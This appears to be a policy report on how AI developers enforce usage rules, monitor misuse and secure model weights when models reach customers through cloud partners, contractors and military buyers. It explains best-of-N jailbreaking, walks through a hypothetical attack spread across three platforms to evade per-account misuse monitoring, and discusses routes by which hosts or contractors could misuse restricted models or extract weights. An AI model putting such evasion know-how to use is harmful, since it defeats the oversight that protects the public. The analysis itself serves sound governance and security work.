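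An evaluator's right to publish may matter most. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did neither. Under terms announced in October, it can no longer veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require redactions.

METR does publish conclusions unfavorable to developers. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

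METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the group's need for good relations with companies influenced the project's design, which included a "silent exit option" for participants. This presumably let companies withdraw without readers learning that they had taken part. METR also left out some supporting details without marking each omission, because it judged that they did not affect its conclusions.

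Redactions can prevent readers from checking an evaluator's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose this and state its main conclusions about risk. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

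## Do a developer's usage rules bind customers who come through a partner?

Developers often sell their models through other companies. A customer who buys through one of them may never have agreed to the developer's usage policy.

### How a rule reaches the customer

A sale through a partner takes at least two contracts. The developer licenses its model to the partner, and the partner sells access to the customer under its own terms. The developer's policy binds the customer only if the partner's terms include it.

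Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, bans military use of its model and licenses the model to Elm, an invented cloud company whose terms forbid only illegal use. An army buys access from Elm and uses the model to plan artillery fire. The army has no agreement with Alder, so it hasn't broken one. If Alder's licence has a flow-down clause that obliges Elm to impose the ban on its customers, Alder can raise the breach with Elm. Without that clause, no one has broken a contract, even though Alder still advertises a ban on military use.

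Outsiders can rarely tell whether such a clause exists, because the licence between the developer and the partner is usually confidential. They can still compare the developer's policy with the partner's terms.

The two largest cloud companies have handled this differently. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure under Microsoft's own terms and code of conduct. On Amazon Bedrock, customers who want another company's model also have to accept that company's licence terms. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock include its usage policy, so a bank that uses Claude there has agreed to Anthropic's rules even though it pays Amazon. Microsoft has since taken a similar approach for some models, including Claude, which it added to its Foundry service in November 2025 under Anthropic's terms. Two teams at the same bank could therefore use Microsoft's platform for the same task and be subject to different rules,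 because one uses an OpenAI model and the other uses Claude.

Amazon's method ensures that the customer has accepted the developer's rules, but not that the customer follows them. Whether the developer can find that out depends largely on who can see the prompts. Some customers have also accepted terms that differ from the policy on the developer's website. Since 2024 Anthropic has made exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

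### A sales pitch to the Pentagon

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. In October 2023, while the ban was in force, a Microsoft employee presented ways the Defense Department could use OpenAI's tools at a department training seminar in Los Angeles. One suggestion was to use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create images for training "battle management systems", which give commanders an overview of a battle and help them direct artillery and airstrikes. The slides did not explain how, but DALL-E could perhaps have produced fake aerial pictures of tank columns to train other software to spot real ones.

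The slides became public in April 2024, after the journalist Jack Poulson found them on a consultancy's website. OpenAI had also presented at the seminar, but The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* reported that the company denied any part in Microsoft's pitch and said it had sold the department no tools. OpenAI also said its policies forbade using its tools to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property, which was the wording of its new policy. The stricter policy in force at the time of the pitch banned "military and warfare", and it is hard to see how training a battle management system could have complied with it.

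Microsoft replied that the slide showed a potential use and that no such work had begun, although the slide described these uses as "common". The company also told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract.

That last answer matters more than the slide. A bullet point in a sales presentation is weak evidence of a plan, and Microsoft may never have sold DALL-E for this purpose. But Microsoft's answer applied to every customer who bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft, which has long sold technology to the American military. Anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would have thought that armies could not use its models. Nothing in the policy showed that an army could buy them from Microsoft under different rules.

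OpenAI may have had some way to object, such as a licence term requiring Microsoft to respect the ban or to consult OpenAI about military customers. Neither company mentioned one when a reporter asked.

### The Israeli military's purchases

Ten months later, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation, that the Israeli military was buying OpenAI's models through Azure. According to internal company information they reviewed, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes.

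The figure for AI use combines the two companies' products. The records did not identify the OpenAI models, but they showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it could check against its own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic into Hebrew. Mednick and colleagues did not trace any of these mistakes to an OpenAI model. The Israeli military said that its analysts examine targets independently and its AI tools had often helped reduce civilian casualties.

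OpenAI answered much as it had about the Pentagon. It said it had no partnership with Israel's military and that its policies prohibited customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Microsoft declined to comment.

OpenAI's answer was probably accurate, but Israel's military did not need a partnership with OpenAI, because it was Microsoft's customer. The use also may not have broken OpenAI's rules, even if they had applied. By 2024 OpenAI allowed "national security use cases that align with our mission", and translating a phone call is not developing a weapon, even if an officer later uses the translation to choose a target.

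Microsoft eventually enforced its own rules. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The following month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, saying that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. A partner's terms can therefore have some force, though Microsoft acted only after journalists had found the problem. The decision was also entirely Microsoft's. An Azure customer who does something that Microsoft permits and OpenAI forbids has little reason to worry that OpenAI will intervene.

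### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft did have one arrangement for deciding together, a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release under procedures dating from 2021. According to Microsoft, a model needed the board's review once it reached capability levels the two companies had agreed on, and staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them.

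In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The users did not know they were trying a new model, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. A Microsoft spokesman first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

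Accounts of who at OpenAI knew about the test are a little confusing. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, yet someone there must have known enough to object. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, lists this omission among the reasons the directors came to distrust him. It also reports that Altman told the directors that winter that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

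OpenAI's directors were supposed to oversee its safety work, but they depended on Altman to tell them what the company's joint committee with Microsoft had decided. When Microsoft bypassed the committee, the directors had no reliable way of finding out.

In October 2023, about a year after the test, Microsoft told the British government that the joint board had reviewed several models, "including GPT-4". This was presumably true by then. But Microsoft's description of the board did not mention India, and an official reading it would naturally have assumed that the board reviewed the model before the public got it.

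The episode came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. A witness who discussed the Indian release thought the model itself had posed little risk, which seems plausible, since GPT-4 went on general sale a few months later without catastrophe. But the companies set up the review because they could not be sure in advance which models were safe, so a partner that can skip it could also release a dangerous model unreviewed.

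David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point about a different model. Musk's lawyers, who were paying him as an expert, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Musk's side still had to prove both claims. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, according to Piedmont Exedra.

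According to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all his claims, including one against Microsoft. The court therefore never had to decide whether skipping a review broke any duty.

There is no public sign that Microsoft faced any consequences for the test in India. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". OpenAI was in a poor position to object because it trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and in 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in it.

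### Claude inside Palantir's software

Anthropic has usually been stricter than OpenAI about military customers, but it too reached them through partners. In November 2024 it announced that it would work with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir's software helps analysts and officers combine information from many sources, and Claude works as a component of it. An officer who asks a question may be using Palantir's product on Amazon's servers and have no contact with Anthropic.

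In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the American military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not say whether this was true. It said that any use of Claude had to comply with its usage policies, but the public could not tell from this whether anyone had followed them.

Anthropic may not have known what happened, because only people with the right security clearance and a reason to look can read the records of a classified operation. Anthropic could ask Palantir, but Palantir might not be free to answer.

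Even asking whether a customer followed the rules can cause trouble for a developer. An American official told reporters that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, and that the question had worried the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon. Whichever account is right, the official treated a supplier's question about compliance as a reason to doubt the supplier. A company that expects this reaction will probably ask less often.

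By then the two sides were arguing about a new contract. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for "all lawful uses", without further restrictions from the company that made them. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaders worried the military might use Claude where it was unreliable or put lives at risk. At the end of February the Pentagon rejected these limits and blacklisted Anthropic, which said it would sue.

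When a customer breaks a usage policy, the developer's normal remedy is to stop selling to that customer. In this case, the customer stopped buying first because the developer would not drop two of its rules.

### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI made two deals with the Pentagon in the same month. In the first, it agreed to provide ChatGPT on the department's internal AI platform and accepted the "all lawful uses" clause. But it supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its ordinary safeguards. Albergotti pointed out that the model could therefore refuse a request that the contract allowed.

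Training a model to refuse certain requests lets the developer keep some control, because the model will refuse them whoever sells it and whatever the customer has signed. This control is fragile because a refusal depends on the model recognising the user's purpose, and a request to translate a phone call looks the same whether or not the caller is a suspect. The developer can also agree to remove the safeguards. Google and xAI had earlier accepted the same clause and removed some of their models' restrictions.

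The second deal came late on the day that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, Altman said that the department had accepted OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. In a memo to staff he described what else OpenAI wanted:

- The models would run only in the cloud, and not on devices such as autonomous weapons.
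- OpenAI researchers with security clearances would track how the military used the models and advise the government on risks.
- OpenAI could keep strengthening its security and monitoring as it learned from real use.

These terms address several of the weaknesses in the Azure and Palantir arrangements. OpenAI has its own contract with the customer, so it doesn't depend on a partner to pass on its rules. Cleared staff can see things that Anthropic apparently could not. A model in the cloud is also easier to update or withdraw than a copy running on a drone.

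Each of them has limits, though. The researchers can advise, but Altman did not claim they could veto anything. Keeping the model in the cloud prevents it from steering a weapon that has lost its connection, but an officer could still ask it for a list of targets and enter them into another system.

The principles may add little. A person familiar with the deal told Axios that the restrictions reflected existing American law and Pentagon policy and were not meant to create new standards. The part of the contract that OpenAI published lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected that the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can legally collect people's social media posts and location data, and a model could combine them into something close to mass surveillance. Within days OpenAI added explicit wording against the intentional use of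 its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. That was an improvement, but the meaning of "intentional" is open to dispute, and any dispute would probably take place in secret.

### Should a supplier have a say?

Many people think Anthropic was wrong to insist. President Trump and defence officials were furious at the idea that a private company could have any say in how the military used technology. Albergotti argued more calmly that the people who will have to answer for a military operation should decide how to use the tools, because no AI company is likely to take responsibility for the results. He also doubted that detailed rules would work, because it is hard to keep such general software out of any particular task.

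This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. A company that sees only part of a classified operation is badly placed to judge it. Usage policies are also an unstable basis for national defence, since a company can change them whenever it likes. OpenAI, for example, dropped its ban on military use in a rewrite that it said made the policy clearer.

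But a company that sets conditions before signing a contract is not overruling the government, which can buy from someone else. Suppliers also know things their customers don't. If a developer's own tests show that its model often mistakes one vehicle for another, the developer's advice against using the model for targeting is closer to an engineer's warning than to a political opinion. The case for deferring to the government is stronger when the developer objects to a lawful and reliable use on moral grounds, or wants to approve individual operations.

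The accountability argument is also weaker for sales abroad. Israel's government answers to Israeli voters and courts, but the people in Gaza whose calls it translated could not vote it out. The argument doesn't apply to most of a cloud platform's business, which is with private companies that don't represent the public.

A developer could fully accept the government's view and say so publicly. But it could not then promise that nobody will use its models to harm people, because it would have given up the right to decide how they are used.

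## Who can watch for misuse when a model runs on another company's cloud?

A developer that sets usage rules also has to find out who breaks them, mostly by examining what customers ask and what the model answers. But many business customers buy AI on the condition that nobody keeps those records. Under the usual arrangement, called zero data retention, the company running the model does not store prompts or outputs after answering a request. A developer that promises both zero data retention and misuse detection has to check for misuse while it handles each request.

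That is enough when a single request reveals a harmful purpose. It works badly against best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 78% (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78). Software that checks each request without keeping a record can't connect the 300 attempts, nearly all of which the model refused. A day's records could show that they all came from one person.

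Some attacks also last much longer than a day of experimenting. In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

### How Amazon Bedrock keeps the developer out

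When a customer buys directly from a developer, one company writes the rules, runs the model and holds any records. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs the model. AWS's *Data protection* describes the process:

1. In each region where it offers Bedrock, AWS keeps a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer. The Bedrock team operates these accounts, and the developers cannot enter them.
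2. The developer delivers its model to AWS.
3. AWS copies the developer's software for running and training the model into the account.
4. Customers send their prompts to this copy. The developer sees neither the prompts and answers nor Bedrock's logs.

Customers liked this separation. According to InfoQ (2026), Bedrock passed companies' procurement and legal reviews because it guaranteed that model developers never saw the data.

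Before June 2026, AWS monitored for misuse itself, entirely with software. According to an early version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) scored prompts and answers for harm, and AWS stored neither. If AWS suspected that a customer had broken AWS's rules or the model developer's, it could email the customer for an explanation and suspend those who did not reply or would not comply. It might also share anonymised classifier results with developers.

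A developer could therefore learn that hacking requests on Bedrock had doubled but not who was sending them, so it could not ban them. It could complain to AWS, or it could withhold its next model, which would punish every Bedrock customer for the conduct of a few. Its best option was to train the model to refuse harmful requests and deliver it with stronger filters. AWS's testers helped Anthropic improve Claude Fable 5's guardrails before the model returned to Bedrock after a temporary withdrawal, the company's security chief wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Requests that trigger the guardrails go to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.

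Customers may not be watching either. AWS leaves Bedrock's logging off by default, so a company that never turned it on would have no record of what an intruder asked the model.

### The retention rule that came with Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards. It also introduced a rule that all prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and other models of similar ability would be kept for 30 days, on every platform. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promised that its staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read those that its software flagged, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they did. Anthropic would delete the rest after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them.

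Customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only after choosing a setting called "provider_data_share", which let AWS keep their data and share it with the developer.

It was hard to tell where the data then went, because the companies' statements seemed to conflict. In its launch post, AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". In a shorter notice about the same launch, AWS (2026) wrote that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS". The June version of AWS's *Data retention* said prompts and outputs were shared with Anthropic for up to 30 days, while Anthropic told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS".

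Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that the accounts could be compatible if the data stayed on AWS's machines and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. That is plausible, but it would not have reassured a hospital's lawyers, who care at least as much about who can read patient files as about whose machines store them.

AWS changed the arrangement when it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It required a different setting, "aws_review", under which Amazon's own staff carry out the human review and Anthropic receives nothing. The current version of AWS's *Data retention*, which also covers Fable 5.2, calls the June setting "legacy" and says that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". That statement covers only the present, so a customer who used Fable 5 in June can't tell from it whether anyone at Anthropic was able to read their prompts.

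A later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and scans it automatically, and that AWS staff may read what the software flags. Anthropic therefore requires a review that AWS performs on conversations Anthropic cannot see, so Anthropic would have little chance of noticing if AWS's reviewers were careless.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

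Also on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store their prompts and outputs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. The systems send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate.

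Suppose a thief steals a bank's access key. Each of the thief's requests may look ordinary, but together they look nothing like the bank's usual work. The software opens a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team then looks up the conversations in the bank's own storage, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read them.

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Two days later, Pogorelec listed EFS as available directly from Anthropic and through AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry "coming soon". On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stays in that company's environment.

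While they wait for EFS, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. On Bedrock this exemption runs until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. While a customer uses the exemption, nobody can look for the slow misuse that Anthropic gave as its reason for the June rule. Anthropic probably judged both that well-known companies posed little risk and that it could not afford to lose their business for several months.

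EFS also depends on the customer being honest. An alert about a stolen key is useful to a bank, but if the customer is itself the attacker, the alert only warns it to be more careful. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully who is eligible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also reports that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of its monitoring window. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to space out their requests to evade detection, but it also prevents customers from judging how much the system could miss.

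### OpenAI's version and the other clouds

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Customers can keep the data themselves or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Here too, software looks for patterns across related requests. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI receives a short signal indicating the type of activity and can use it to decide whether to act, according to CDO Magazine. OpenAI's staff do not see the conversation.

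This works better against a dishonest customer, because OpenAI can act even if the customer ignores an alert. But OpenAI may have to decide whether to suspend a customer without seeing the evidence. A security firm that tests its clients' networks could easily set off an alert, and might have to show OpenAI its confidential records to clear itself. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reported that customers can choose to share data to support an appeal.

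OpenAI began rolling the system out on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, because the law requires it to report them. Its current terms also let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It would then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law required it.

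These terms cover customers who buy directly from OpenAI. On Bedrock, AWS keeps OpenAI traffic only if a classifier flags it, stores it for up to 30 days, and checks it with software. In October, Google also began offering OpenAI's models in a private preview (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*).

Claude customers also get different arrangements depending on where they buy. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, retained data stays inside Google's cloud for customers who buy there. A Microsoft Foundry customer with zero retention has to open a separate Azure subscription to use Fable. Besides Bedrock, AWS sells Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles retained data as it does for direct customers. A purchasing manager could easily mistake it for Bedrock and send Anthropic data that the company had chosen Bedrock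 to protect.

In the table, "not stated" means Anthropic does not give the answer in its retention terms. AWS documents its power to suspend customers; the other entries in the last column are inferences from who sells or runs the service.

| Model and route | Who stores the data | Who scans it | Who reads flagged conversations | Who can suspend the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
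| Claude Fable, from Anthropic with EFS | The customer | Anthropic | The customer's staff | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable, on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff | AWS |
| Claude Fable, on Bedrock or Google Cloud with EFS | The customer | AWS or Google | The customer's staff | AWS or Google |
| Claude Fable, on Google Cloud without EFS | Google, for 30 days | Not stated | Not stated | Google |
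| Claude Fable, on Microsoft Foundry | Not stated; kept for 30 days | Not stated | Not stated | Probably Microsoft |
| OpenAI models, from OpenAI with Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | OpenAI | The customer's staff | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models, on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS describes only automated checks | AWS |

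### Were the customers right to object?

Banks, hospitals and law firms had practical reasons to reject the June rule. Many must follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers or unpublished financial information, and those rules don't allow access by an outside reviewer. If another company stores their sensitive data, they may also have to notify all their customers and change contracts. European data protection law allows such storage for a legitimate purpose, but a company would have to document its purpose and legal basis. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the restriction by reporting that storing such data violates that law.

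Securosis objected instead to how AWS introduced the rule. Security teams got no warning, and anyone with the right key could switch a whole account to data sharing with a single command. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning sharing on, but it only later published guidance on blocking the setting. Even customers who thought the retention was justified could reasonably expect more notice before AWS changed who might read their data.

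The developers are right that some memory is necessary. As the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. But this doesn't establish that the records have to be kept for 30 days or that the developer has to hold them. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic has never argued for 30 days in particular. A month of prompts from banks and law firms would tempt thieves, and the Mercor breach showed how much one careless supplier can expose.

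Less than three months after imposing the rule, Anthropic announced an automated design that doesn't require its own staff to read anything. The rule may therefore have been stricter than necessary to detect misuse, although Anthropic may not have had the design ready in June.

The new designs leave customers with more work because, as Gogia observed, zero retention moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it. Wells Fargo, which helped to design EFS, can presumably afford staff to answer alerts at any hour. A smaller company might leave alerts unread over a weekend while a thief uses a stolen key.

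### One attack on three platforms

Suppose an attacker has stolen access keys from three companies and plans to break into a water utility. In the first week, the attacker uses an insurer's account on Bedrock to ask Claude which remote-access software water utilities commonly use. In the fifth week, the attacker uses a retailer's account on Google Cloud to ask Claude to explain a known flaw in one of those programs. In the tenth week, the attacker uses a design studio's account with Anthropic to fix a script that checks whether a computer has the flaw.

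To AWS's software, the traffic looks like an insurer asking about network products, which insurers do when they price cyber risk. The traffic on Google's cloud looks like an IT department preparing to install a patch. Anthropic sees only the script, which a legitimate administrator might also want, and cannot tell that Claude answered the earlier questions too. Each company whose key the attacker stole has at most one odd conversation in its records and no alert to prompt a search. By the tenth week, any records that AWS and Google kept under the 30-day rule are gone.

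One of the companies might notice that its key was stolen and replace it. The attacker would then keep using the other two keys, or buy access to an OpenAI model.

Anthropic argued that it needed to retain data to compare activity across accounts as well as over time. That becomes difficult when each customer holds its own records, and more so when each cloud company keeps all the data inside its own environment. The anonymised results that AWS once offered developers would not help, because they do not identify anyone. Companies could instead exchange details such as IP addresses or payment information without revealing any prompts. Anthropic used information from industry partners when it traced the accounts that were copying Claude's outputs, so some sharing is possible. Its announcement of EFS mentions no such exchange, which would require AWS to tell a developer something about AWS's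 customers, and AWS designed Bedrock to avoid that.

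## Are restricted models and model weights safe in partners' hands?

An attacker with stolen keys still has to send every request to a server run by the developer or a cloud company, and either company can cancel the keys. But someone who copies the model weights can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like and train away its safeguards, and nothing the developer does later will affect their copy. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

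Partners can put both restricted models and weights at risk, because contractors and early customers use the models and cloud companies hold copies of the weights. There is good evidence that contractors have misused their access. The concern about cloud companies so far rests on an argument about what they could do with the weights, and the man who made that argument does not claim that any company has done so.

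### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted these companies to strengthen their defences before a wider release. Mozilla, for example, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the forum's members look for unreleased AI models and that one person involved worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group also used information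 about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. A theft from one supplier therefore seems to have helped people abuse their access at another.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that it had access. What it did with the model is less certain. A person familiar with the matter said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity purposes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group would have had reason to say this even if it had used the model for hacking.

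Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. But the group wanted the model, and could use it without getting into Anthropic's network.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. His worry is sensible, but the leak reportedly happened through a contractor. Choosing 40 careful customers offers little protection if people at a data-labelling firm can also reach the model. Lindner also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have breached the model.

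### What Anthropic disclosed in August

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an Anthropic risk report on 14 August described an incident in which a few contractors at data-labelling vendors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The unauthorised access was possible for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two of them. This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the model and dates fit, although The Next Web does not connect the two.

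Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It could act that quickly because the contractors never had a copy of the model. Nobody took weights or customer data. Detecting the problem took longer than containing it, and a developer can't cancel access until it knows about it.

During those two weeks, Mythos Preview was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. This was part of a larger gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody reviewed what the filters would have caught.

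Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic concluded that many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled people seeking such weapons. A would-be attacker could probably have got a job that involved asking the models dangerous questions to provoke them into misbehaving.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 transcripts of deliberate provocation chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

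This makes it unlikely that many contractors were seeking weapons, but it is weaker evidence that none were. An attacker would have been hardest to spot among the people whose job was to provoke the models. If three of those 378 transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time ((348/378) × (347/377) × (346/376) ≈ 0.78).

Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

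### Habryka's argument about cloud hosts

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contained a security standard called ASL-3. Anthropic first applied it that month, to Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The standard required models to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal their weights, including organised criminals, terrorists and "corporate espionage teams".

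Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. The argument in Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Weights are no safer than the companies that host them.
2. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, and did not exempt teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
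3. All three companies host Claude in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive ordered it, an espionage team at one of them could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Habryka inferred the third from the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude, which suggested that the weights were not confined to a few specially guarded sites. He also doubted that Anthropic had cameras in these data centres or entry logs that the host couldn't alter.

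For the fourth premise, Habryka cited a paper Anthropic had published on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Most of the protections the paper recommended were not standard practice in data centres, so he suspected that Anthropic's hosts lacked them too. That is suggestive, but Anthropic could have persuaded its hosts to adopt them before it published the paper.

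The policy made an exception for about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to exploit previously unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that this exception didn't help Anthropic, because a host's staff would not need such flaws to reach machines in their own building. He also argued that if Amazon and Google were skilled enough to count among the ten, too many other organisations would also qualify.

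Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%, though he thought it about 50% likely that at least one had a team capable of the theft. If the 6% held every year, the chance over five years would be about 27% (1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27), but the 6% was itself a guess. He expected an attempt to cause a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's emissions fraud, and said that Anthropic's choice of hosts was not especially reckless.

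The low odds of an attack don't mean Anthropic kept its promise, because it named the kinds of attacker it would protect against and didn't limit the promise to those likely to try. But the low odds are a reason to worry less about it.

### Who counts as an insider?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka agreed that Anthropic would be keeping its promise if Clinton meant that a host could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing.

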